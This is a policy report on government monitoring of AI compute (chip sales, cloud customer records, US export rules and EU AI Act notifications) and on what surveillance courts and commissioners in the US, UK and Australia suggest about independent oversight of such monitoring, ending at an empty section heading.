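# Independent oversight of compute monitoring: what surveillance courts, commissioners and review boards can teach

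## What is compute monitoring, and why might it need an overseer?

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. It comes from specialized chips, housed by the thousand in data centers. Compute monitoring is when a government collects and uses records about who owns, rents or uses large amounts of this power. In the strongest forms, the government also inspects what the chips are doing. Governments have begun gathering some of these records and have proposed gathering more. Much of the work will have to happen out of public view because the records contain trade secrets and sometimes concern national security.

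Democracies have faced a similar difficulty with wiretaps and intercepted messages, and some created special bodies to check their own agencies. These include the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner and Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor. Whether compute monitoring needs such a check depends on what the records reveal and what officials can do with them.

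### Why governments look to compute

To build an AI system, a developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for compute as a point of control on this difference. Outsiders can detect a large AI data center because it holds thousands of chips and uses a great deal of power. Sellers can withhold chips from buyers, and officials can count chips and the operations they perform. A few companies also dominate key steps in chipmaking. The paper estimates that AI data center chips were only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a government could monitor them without monitoring phones and laptops.

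*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it, or even released it. Governments therefore use the size of the training run as a rough stand-in for risk, and a common threshold is $10^{26}$ operations. But AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, beat human experts with fewer than $10^{23}$ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Each such case gives officials a reason to ask for a lower threshold, and therefore for records on more customers.

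### What compute records reveal

Billing data alone give an official a fair estimate of a training run. The sum multiplies the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, by the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and by the time in seconds. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's H100 chip at 990 trillion operations per second and assume that training achieves 30% of it. A customer who rents 40,000 of them for 100 days then performs

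$$40{,}000 \times (990 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.3 \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.03 \times 10^{26}$$

operations, which is just over the threshold. Nobody has looked at a line of the customer's code.

Cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, hold much more information about their customers than billing records. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used interviews and privacy policies to work out what providers know. Providers have customers' names, payment details and the internet addresses they log in from. They also know which hardware a customer rented and for how long, which the customer can hardly falsify. They track power draw and network traffic to keep the service running well, and some also track how hard each chip is working. Their services are normally designed so that they cannot see customers' code and data.

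A provider can often use power draw and network traffic to tell what kind of job is running. Large training runs tend to use tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, with little external traffic. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that classifiers recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That result comes from cooperative settings, and Ansari adds that no one has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

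An official with these records could therefore learn which company is preparing a large model, roughly how large it is, when the run began and who is paying. AI companies guard this information. Sastry and colleagues note that developers increasingly withhold the amount of compute behind their main models, and that some of the details regulators want may be known to only a select group inside the company. A rival with these figures could work out how much it would cost to catch up.

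Providers' files may also hold personal data, including employees' names, email addresses and identity documents, and web cookies that record the sites those employees have visited. Most customers are not training anything large. The bulk of compute goes to running finished models for their daily users, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

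### The stages of monitoring

Proposals for compute monitoring range from requiring paperwork to building in an off switch. The table orders them by how much each intrudes on an individual company's affairs. A "workload" is a computing job, such as training a model.

| Stage | What the government does | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and locations | Collects sales and shipping papers; checks where chips are | Who owns how many chips, and where |
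| Identification of cloud customers | Makes cloud providers verify who rents from them | Names, owners and countries of customers |
| Reports of large training runs | Requires notice of runs above a set size | Who is training a large model, and when |
| A demand for one customer's records | Orders a provider to hand over its file on a named customer | Bills, hardware, hours, log-in details |
| Technical inspection of a workload | Measures or examines what the customer's chips are computing | The type of job and, at the extreme, code and data |
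| An order to cut off service | Makes a provider stop serving a customer | No information; the customer's work stops |

The order is only approximate, because even checking where chips are can lead to an inspector visiting a data center. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates document checks as "not invasive", along with a method in which trusted servers time a chip's replies to estimate how far away it is. It rates on-site inspection as invasive, but there are reasons to want it anyway. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, inspectors were shown non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers after the real machines had left.

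Customer identification borrows from the "know your customer" rules that banks use to check who is behind an account. Proposals differ in how much they would cover. Sastry and colleagues would apply it only to direct buyers of very large amounts of compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have providers log all use under verified identities, let regulators inspect the logs, and deny large-scale compute to anyone unverified. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes the objection that such checks conflict with privacy rules, and describes a more limited design for some services, in which software keeps a log only when a precise trigger points to a particular misuse.

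Heim and colleagues suggest a similar way to limit the data the government holds on training runs. Providers could keep the measurements to themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The government would then hold fewer files, but a private company would make the first judgment about suspicion, and no one else could see it do so.

The methods differ most in technical inspection. A provider cannot currently check what data went into a model without looking directly at the customer's code or data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls re-running part of a customer's workload "quite invasive" and security cameras much less so. Meters inside the chips might one day replace both, but Ansari rates them as still needing research and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4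 more years to be in enough chips.

Cutting off a customer is technically easy because compute providers already control access to their machines. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that they could refuse service to unlicensed firms. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) goes further, listing kill switches on chips and limits on sales of consumer hardware. Heim and colleagues want such powers to come with a process for appeal and correction. A mistaken cut-off could halt a company's business the same day, a more serious harm than the embarrassment a mistaken demand for records may cause.

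Intrusion also depends on how many people a measure covers. An inspection examines one workload closely, while a reporting rule collects less detail but covers every customer, including those nobody suspects of anything. An overseer who worried only about the bottom rows of the table would miss most of the people whose information is on file.

### What could go wrong

In one of the founding papers on compute governance, Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use it to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. They expect visibility rules to concentrate information in places that attract thieves, and they expect powerful companies to try to influence the regulator for their own benefit. An attacker could also seize control of a mechanism that disables chips remotely.

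Heim and colleagues add that states would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained. They cite China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges companies to assist state intelligence work when directed, and US orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that in 2022 required Microsoft to give access to between 42,000 and 43,996 accounts. Neither example is evidence of abuse or concerns AI training, but both give reason to expect that intelligence agencies would take an interest in a cloud provider's files.

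Writers disagree about how much weight this deserves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that the risks from dangerous AI will probably outweigh the costs of monitoring in most cases. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) takes those risks no less seriously, but predicts that worries about privacy and authoritarianism will make minimally invasive methods more politically feasible. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, also urges narrow rules, and examines challenges under the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects speech, and Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. People who think the danger justifies deep inspection have even more reason to want an overseer, because they are proposing to give officials more power.

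An overseer might still be needed even with better technology. Sastry and colleagues imagine hardware that sends a regulator only a single bit, meaning "complied" or "did not comply". The government would hold much less information, but officials would still choose which rule the bit tests and what happens when someone fails to comply. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) favors building such mechanisms into chips, but sees "significant potential for abuse" in a global regime to control compute. It proposes that states commit to using the system only against genuine threats to international security, and perhaps write protections into their constitutions. Someone would have to be able to check whether governments were keeping that commitment.

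### Watching companies and watching the government

Most proposals for compute oversight are about overseeing companies. Heim and colleagues recommend licenses, whistleblower schemes and spot checks on cloud providers. They also recommend extra scrutiny when the provider and the AI developer are the same firm, because the two then share a motive to report falsely. Avellar and Grunewald propose that private auditors check chip exporters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on AI chips, would accredit the auditors.

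*Who Can Say No?* (2026) also focuses on the companies. It sets out a detailed plan for a new, independent foundation that would ask AI organizations who controls their systems. A good answer would include a named person, a date, a number, and either a stop that someone had used or independently tested or an honest statement that neither had happened. The foundation would publish its verdicts but would have no power to stop anyone. It would dissolve if no laboratory or fund took part within two years.

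Watching the government is a separate job. It involves asking whether the agency had legal grounds for its demand, whether an official searched the file for some other purpose, and whether the facts behind a cut-off order were true. An auditor who depends on BIS for accreditation would be badly placed to ask BIS these questions.

The case for an overseer is stronger for demands for records than for cut-off orders. A customer notices at once when it is cut off, and the companies concerned are rich, employ lawyers and can go to court by themselves. But a demand for records goes to the cloud provider, and the customer cannot challenge it if it never hears of it, which may well happen. The provider has less reason to object because it has less at stake in the customer's secrets than the customer has.

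The literature on this second job is thin. Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails. Four mainly limit what governments monitor: exclude small-scale compute, use privacy-preserving technology, control in advance only where the harm would be too large to remedy later, and revisit the thresholds often. The fifth is legal safeguards. Statutes would limit the information regulators can request and the companies they can cover. Procedural safeguards would include public consultation on new rules, whistleblower protection, inspectors general (watchdogs inside an agency), consumer advocates, judicial review, advisory boards and public reports. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites Sastry and colleagues and gives much the same list. The list is sensible, but how much it protects anyone depends on details that the original proposal leaves open: who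 would appoint the board, which secret files an inspector could open, and whether a court would rule before or after the agency acts.

### Three kinds of oversight

To illustrate the choices with invented figures, suppose that 30 cloud providers report to a government agency every quarter on 2,000 customers in all. Each year the agency also makes 150 demands for individual customers' records, carries out 12 technical inspections and issues 3 emergency orders to cut off service. The providers file 120 reports a year, which contain 8,000 entries if each customer appears once a quarter. The agency takes 165 actions a year aimed at particular customers, or about three a week.

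An overseer might approve an act before it happens, which is called prior authorization. The agency explains to an independent person or court why it wants a certain customer's records, then waits for approval. A small panel of judges could handle three requests a week. But the agency receives the 8,000 routine entries without requesting each one, so the panel would never see them unless the law also required its approval for the reporting program.

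In an after-the-fact review, an inspector could compare a sample of the 150 demands with the evidence behind each one, or check which officials had searched the quarterly reports and why. This can catch an agency that did something different from what it told the judge, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a company's secrets.

The remaining kind of oversight examines whether the law itself is sound, and it can find fault even when every official has obeyed the rules. It is needed partly because thresholds can become outdated. The compute behind leading AI systems has doubled about every six months, according to a figure Ansari cites, so a fixed threshold that once covered a few very large companies will cover more companies each year. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the worry that it could come to cover much of the industry, and want regulators to review such rules at least annually. In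 the invented country, 2,000 customers could become 10,000 without a single unlawful demand. The judge would still approve proper requests and the inspector would still find the files in order, so someone else would have to ask whether the agency should be collecting so much.

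## Who checks the government's use of compute reports today?

The United States and the European Union both collect records about AI compute, but neither has created a body to check how officials use them. In the US, most of the records go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as a condition of selling AI chips abroad. In the EU, they go to the European Commission under the AI Act. Only general checks apply. A company can sue, though Congress has barred most lawsuits over US export controls. An inspector general can open an audit, and a legislator can ask for the files.

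### The reporting duties of 2023 and 2024

The first American scheme applied to AI developers directly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. The order required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They also had to describe how they protected the finished model and how it had performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

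BIS proposed two rules in 2024 to make this routine. The January proposal would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help in cyberattacks. The September proposal would have required developers to tell BIS every quarter about large training runs planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to meet the threshold.

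President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finalized either proposal. The September proposal then had no order to carry out. The January proposal also drew on an order Trump had signed in 2021, so a later government could return to it fairly easily.

Neither proposal assigned anyone outside BIS to inspect how the bureau used the reports. The Defense Production Act did restrict the publication of confidential filings, and it let companies sue in the ordinary way, which the export-control law does not.

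### What BIS collects now

Since then BIS has gathered compute records through export licenses. In January 2026 it dropped its presumption of denial for licenses to sell China chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200, and set conditions instead. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires an exporter to tell BIS how the buyer screens its own customers, and to list intended remote users that are based, or have a parent company based, in China, Russia or six other places. A firm that rents these chips can therefore appear in US government files because an exporter reported it. BIS may be receiving few such lists at the moment, since Nvidia has said it stopped selling licensed H200s to China (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

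A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centers anywhere outside the US that rent out large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who knowingly supplies such a data center with advanced chips needs a license. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. With the figure of 990 trillion operations for Nvidia's H100, at 16 bits, the threshold comes to

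$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{990 \times 16} \approx 758$$

chips. At the 30% efficiency assumed earlier, a customer with 758 H100s would need about 14 years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. The rule therefore reaches customers a long way below the largest AI developers. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls the threshold "notably low".

BIS expects the exporter to obtain and keep records of each foreign data center's customer checks, including whether a customer has Chinese or other restricted owners, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. It does not ask data centers to submit their customer lists every month. WilmerHale notes that if a data center refuses or cannot answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation. A data center that wants American chips will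 probably answer. To show that none of its customers has a Chinese parent, it has to check all of them, so the resulting files will also cover Malaysian and French firms the rule does not target.

BIS does receive monthly reports on some sales. The rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. It exempts buyers with a US headquarters or parent if the supplier reports each transaction. According to the National Law Review, the reports give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, the quantity, its processing power and the date.

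Companies had no chance to comment before the rule took effect. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that already serve the restricted customers must get a license by mid-February, 90 days after the effective date.

### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote chip rentals. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the Senate had still not passed it in mid-November. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

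The Chip Security Act is closer to becoming law. It would make the Commerce Department require a way of verifying whether exported chips have been diverted, and would make chipmakers report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including on-site audits. In early December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, Eastland reports, though Congress had yet to pass the package. If it does, BIS will be able to learn where chips are as well as who bought them.

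### What the Export Control Reform Act takes away

A company that thinks a US agency has acted unlawfully can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can throw out a decision that is arbitrary, lacks evidence or goes beyond the agency's powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis for BIS's chip rules, exempts export-control decisions from that kind of review. The same clause lets BIS issue rules without first publishing a draft for comment, and BIS invoked that part in January.

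Companies still have some remedies. If BIS denies a company a license, the company can appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS. A company facing a civil fine gets a formal hearing. Federal courts will still hear claims that BIS violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its statute, but claims of the second type rarely succeed, as the Supreme Court noted in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

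This matters for the November rule because its legal basis is open to doubt. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to tell companies that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing power. BIS had also pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. In an ordinary lawsuit, a cloud company could argue that BIS has now taken that power without waiting for Congress, and a judge would decide what the statute means. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the company instead has to show that BIS went so far outside the law that even the exemption cannot protect it.

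The Act also bars BIS from making license applications, required reports and similar records public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. Companies have good reason to want this, but it means that a journalist cannot use a freedom-of-information request to find out which customers BIS has been looking into.

The clause allows some people outside BIS to see the records. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy help review license applications, and the Act directs officials to share information that bears on enforcement. A congressional committee responsible for export controls is entitled to the records if either its chair or its senior minority member asks, so the minority party can get them without the majority's agreement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, also has access.

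Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, BIS needs approval from the White House budget office before it can require companies to fill in a form. In its January rule, BIS estimates that a license application takes 29.7 minutes. The budget office can ask whether a form is useful and how long it takes, but it does not later check who has read the answers.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU collects compute reports from developers, as the US briefly did. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will.

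Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also had enforcement powers. It can demand a developer's technical documents, which include the compute used in training, and evaluate the model itself. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it demands information, the Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. A reviewer can then compare the stated purpose with how officials later used the information.

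The Commission's AI Office handles the files and may share some with national regulators or with independent experts it appoints to evaluate a model. The Act binds all of them to confidentiality. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is harmless despite its size. If that fails, the developer has two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. The EU courts can also cancel, reduce or raise a fine.

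European developers are therefore much better able than American exporters to dispute an agency's requests for information, but not much better able to find out how the agency uses what they submit. The European Data Protection Supervisor can investigate how the Commission handles personal data, but the size of a training run is not personal data. The European Ombudsman takes complaints of poor administration and can open inquiries without one, but has no standing duty to examine these files. If an official looked through a developer's compute figures to help a European competitor, the developer would probably find out only through a leak.

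### Could an existing US body step in?

The Commerce Department's inspector general comes closest to checking how the government uses compute reports. The inspector general can audit BIS without waiting for a complaint and has a legal right to the department's records. But the same office also oversees the Census Bureau, the weather service and the patent office, and it doesn't have to examine compute records in any given year. Its authority is also limited to the Commerce Department, so if BIS passed a file to the Defense Department, a different inspector general would have to investigate what happened to it there.

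Congressional committees can ask broader questions, including whether BIS should be collecting so much. So far they have mostly asked why it does not catch more smugglers. In June 2026 two members of the Senate Banking Committee introduced a BIS reform bill that would create technical advisory committees on export controls and order a review of a 2025 rule against chip smuggling (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). At a televised Banking Committee hearing in December, Eastland reports, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about his company's compliance. Legislators have much more incentive to pursue a chipmaker suspected of supplying China than to defend a foreign cloud customer named in a file.

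The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which approves surveillance in secret, will never review a monthly sales report to BIS, because it can approve only what Congress has listed. The list includes wiretaps, physical searches, devices that log who contacts whom, and yearly certifications under Section 702, the provision for surveillance of foreigners abroad through US companies. The court would therefore be involved if an intelligence agency wiretapped a data center. The list also includes demands for business records, but since a broader version of that power expired in 2020, new investigations can use it only against common carriers, such as airlines, and against hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. A cloud provider is a poor fit for any of these categories. The FBI must also give reasons to believe that the records concern a foreign power or its agent, which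 would exclude most AI companies.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which has lost its quorum, has a statutory mandate to review what the government does to protect the country from terrorism. That might cover a program to stop terrorists from using AI to design a pathogen, but it almost certainly doesn't cover rules that keep computing power from Chinese companies. A president could ask the board for advice on other subjects, as a 2013 order did by having the Department of Homeland Security consult it on cybersecurity and privacy, but that would not give it a standing right to inspect BIS. The board also exists to protect people's privacy and liberties, while most compute records are company secrets.

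Congress could amend either statute. For the FISC, it would have to create a new type of application and decide who may file it, because BIS has no role in the court's current procedures. The PCLOB would need only a few words added to its mandate and members to carry it out.

### Auditors check companies

Recent AI oversight efforts have produced more plans for auditors, but those auditors would check companies rather than the government. Illinois's SB 315 deals with outside audits of AI developers. The White House Accord of September 2026, which Trump signed with six technology companies, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and its auditors would have no role in reviewing BIS's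 files.

The January chip rule also requires an outside laboratory in the US to test a sample from each shipment and check that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The laboratory may not hold a financial stake in the exporter or the buyer, but it still depends on BIS, which can withdraw its qualification "at any time and for any reason".

### The intelligence director's new role

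In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of AI policy. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces Trump's announcement of October 4. The administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence." Clayton leads the new task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon technology official and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) notes that the job takes Clayton into domestic technology and economic policy.

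The announcement of Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" doesn't give it power to monitor compute or to oversee those who do. Its task is to coordinate federal agencies and their dealings with companies and the public. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and is expected to look at how companies report AI-related breaches and hacks, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters. That review is the closest the force comes to monitoring. The administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.

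The appointment still affects the case for an overseer, because an intelligence chief will join officials' discussions of what AI companies should disclose. Security officials already help shape the chip rules. In its press release on the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. There is no public evidence that intelligence agencies are searching BIS's compute records.

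### Are ordinary checks enough?

There is a reasonable case for leaving things as they are. Exporters have filed license applications for decades without a special court or commissioner to protect them. A monthly report contains product codes and quantities, not private messages. Banks send the Treasury confidential reports on customers' suspicious transactions, and no judge approves each one. On this view, a sales report is business paperwork, and a new overseer would add delay and cost for BIS, which already struggles to keep track of the chips. If BIS misbehaves, the inspector general and Congress can deal with it.

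The opposing view is that these records are becoming more like intelligence files. The government wants them for national security, keeps them from the public and can share them with other departments. Many of the companies in the files cannot challenge them because they never learn of them, just as customers may not learn of a demand served on their cloud provider.

The first view is persuasive for the EU's notifications, where the developer files its own report and can go to court. It is weaker for American export controls, because it relies on ordinary checks that Congress has partly removed. Restoring the right to sue would be simple and would help chip exporters and data centers a good deal, but it would do little for their customers, who need someone with access to the files to review them without being asked. The only person with that power over BIS today is an inspector general, who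 may be busy auditing the census in a given year.

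## What are the four oversight bodies, and what can each one decide?

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and the UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner rule on individual requests and can refuse one before an agency acts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studies whole programs, and Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor studies the laws behind them, but neither can refuse anything.

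Suppose an engineer at a cloud provider has access to its customers' files. The security services suspect she is copying them for a foreign government and want to read her messages. What happens next depends on the country she lives in.

### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

For decades American presidents ordered national security wiretaps on their own authority. In the mid-1970s a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that the government had also used them against journalists, protesters and Martin Luther King Jr. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which made the government apply to a new court, the FISC, for permission.

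The FISC has 11 judges, all of them federal trial judges whom the Chief Justice picks for a single term of up to seven years. They keep their ordinary caseload in their home courts and take turns on duty at the FISC, usually for a week at a time.

If the engineer is American, FBI agents first set out what they know about her. Justice Department lawyers turn this into an application, and a federal officer swears to the facts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the application must describe the target, the information the FBI wants and how long the surveillance will last. It must also propose "minimization" procedures, which limit what the FBI collects and keeps about other Americans. A senior official, such as the FBI director, certifies that the surveillance aims to collect foreign intelligence that ordinary investigation could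 not reasonably obtain. The Attorney General or a senior deputy must then approve the application.

The court's rules normally require a draft of the application a week in advance. The court's lawyers read it and raise problems, so the Justice Department can fix or drop a weak application before a judge formally rules on it. The judge usually hears only from the government. In a case that raises a new legal question, the judge can bring in an outside lawyer to give another view, but that lawyer does not represent the engineer, who knows nothing about the case.

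To approve the surveillance, the judge must find probable cause that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power, and that a foreign power or its agent is using the email account or is about to. American courts describe probable cause as a fair probability, not proof. To count as an agent, an American must knowingly gather intelligence in secret for a foreign power, in a way that breaks or may break US criminal law. The judge cannot base the finding solely on political speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.

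Judges decide those facts for themselves, but they have much less say over whether the surveillance is worth doing. If the target is an American, the judge can reject the senior official's certificate only if it is clearly wrong, and if the target is a foreigner, the judge only checks that the certificate exists. The statute doesn't require the judge to weigh the value of the intelligence against the intrusion on the engineer's privacy.

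An order against an American lasts up to 90 days. Orders against foreigners can run longer, in some cases for a year. The order requires the email company to help and the FBI to follow the minimization procedures. If the FBI wants more time, it has to apply again, and a judge has to make new findings.

A judge who refuses an application must give written reasons, and the government cannot take the same application to another FISC judge. It can appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, a panel of three judges, and then to the Supreme Court. The engineer cannot appeal an approval, because she does not know about it. If prosecutors later use the messages against her, they must tell her, and an ordinary court can examine whether the surveillance was lawful.

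The Attorney General can authorize some surveillance for up to a year without a court order, according to the Congressional Research Service. The surveillance must cover only channels that foreign powers alone use, or technical signals from property they openly control, and the Attorney General must swear that it is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

Under Section 702, the court has approved yearly certifications for a whole program without ruling on each target. Congress had still not renewed Section 702 by mid-November, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. Unless Congress renews it, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each such target once the existing approvals expire in March 2027.

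### The UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner

If the engineer lives in Britain, a minister and a judge must both approve an interception warrant. Until the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, ministers signed these warrants alone, and commissioners checked a selection afterwards. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about American and British mass surveillance. Three expert reviews of the British system followed, which together made 198 recommendations (Home Office, 2023).

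The reviewers disagreed about who should issue warrants. David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, wanted judges to do it. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee wanted ministers to keep that power because they answer to voters. Parliament settled on the double lock, under which a minister signs the warrant and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it before it takes effect.

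The Act also replaced three earlier watchdogs with a single Investigatory Powers Commissioner (IPC), who must have held high judicial office. The prime minister appoints the IPC and the other Judicial Commissioners for renewable three-year terms. According to the Home Office, there were 15 other Judicial Commissioners in early 2023. They work with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which employs inspectors and lawyers, as well as officials who rule on requests for less intrusive data.

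### One British warrant, step by step

In the engineer's case, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, applies to the Home Secretary. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* reserves interception applications for the heads of the intelligence services and a short list of police, tax, defense and foreign authorities, so a local council could not apply.

The Home Secretary must personally decide whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. IPCO's *Authorisations* lists the permitted grounds as national security, serious crime, and the country's economic well-being. Under the Act, economic well-being counts only where it also bears on national security, so the minister could not order interception simply to help a British company win a contract. A warrant is proportionate if the expected benefit justifies the intrusion. A warrant to read every message the engineer has sent in ten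 years might fail this test even if the case for reading last month's was strong.

The papers then go to a Judicial Commissioner, who reviews the minister's conclusions on both points. The commissioner can ask for more information, and MI5 sometimes withdraws an application instead of answering. IPCO counts such withdrawals as evidence that the commissioners are useful. It also encourages agencies to brief it early on unusual requests, so that staff or commissioners can offer a non-binding view. Like the FISC's review of drafts, this can fix a bad application early, but it leaves outsiders fewer formal refusals to count.

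If the commissioner approves, the warrant lasts six months, about twice as long as the FISC's order against an American. The minister and a commissioner must both approve any renewal. A commissioner who refuses has to give written reasons, and the minister can ask the IPC to reconsider the decision personally. If the IPC also refuses, the warrant cannot go ahead.

In an emergency, however, the minister can issue a warrant first and seek approval afterwards. If the target is a member of a legislature such as the House of Commons, the prime minister must also approve the warrant, an arrangement the British call the "triple lock".

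According to an IPCO annual report, the double lock also covers technical capability notices, which require a company to keep the technical means to comply with later warrants. A Judicial Commissioner must agree that the notice is necessary and that its requirements for the company are proportionate.

### How deeply does the commissioner look?

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires commissioners to apply the principles of judicial review, the procedure for challenging an official decision in court. Under the traditional Wednesbury test, named after a 1947 case, a judge who disagrees with a decision can overturn it only if no reasonable official could have made it.

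Critics of the bill feared that its reference to judicial review would make the commissioner's approval a formality. A commissioner who thought a warrant unnecessary might still have to approve it because the minister's view was not absurd. Parliament added an instruction that commissioners take enough care to protect privacy, but kept the reference to judicial review.

The commissioners set much of their own standard of review in an advisory notice that IPCO published in 2018. Computer Weekly's *Regulator takes tougher line than expected on surveillance warrants* reports that they would ask four questions in place of the Wednesbury test: whether the aim was important enough to limit a fundamental right, whether the warrant would serve that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would be enough, and whether the result struck a fair balance. They also expected agencies to disclose anything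 that weakened their case.

The commissioners said they would give ministers "a very wide margin of judgment" on whether a warrant was a legitimate way to pursue foreign policy or national security aims. In the engineer's case, a commissioner could press MI5 on why it needs her messages when her employer's access logs might show what she copied. The commissioner would be much more reluctant to question the Home Secretary's opinion that the foreign government is a serious threat. A warrant concerning a company's AI training run would probably rest heavily on that kind of opinion, so the commissioner would defer on the point the company most wanted to dispute.

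The notice is also only guidance. IPCO says the notice does not bind the commissioners and that they may revise it. New commissioners could read the Act more timidly even if Parliament did not amend it.

Anderson (2023), in *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, calls strong independent scrutiny the Act's "hallmark". He helped design the system, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But on paper the British test goes further than the American one in an important respect. A FISC judge asks whether the engineer is probably a foreign agent, while a Judicial Commissioner also has to ask whether reading her messages is proportionate.

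### Records and inspections

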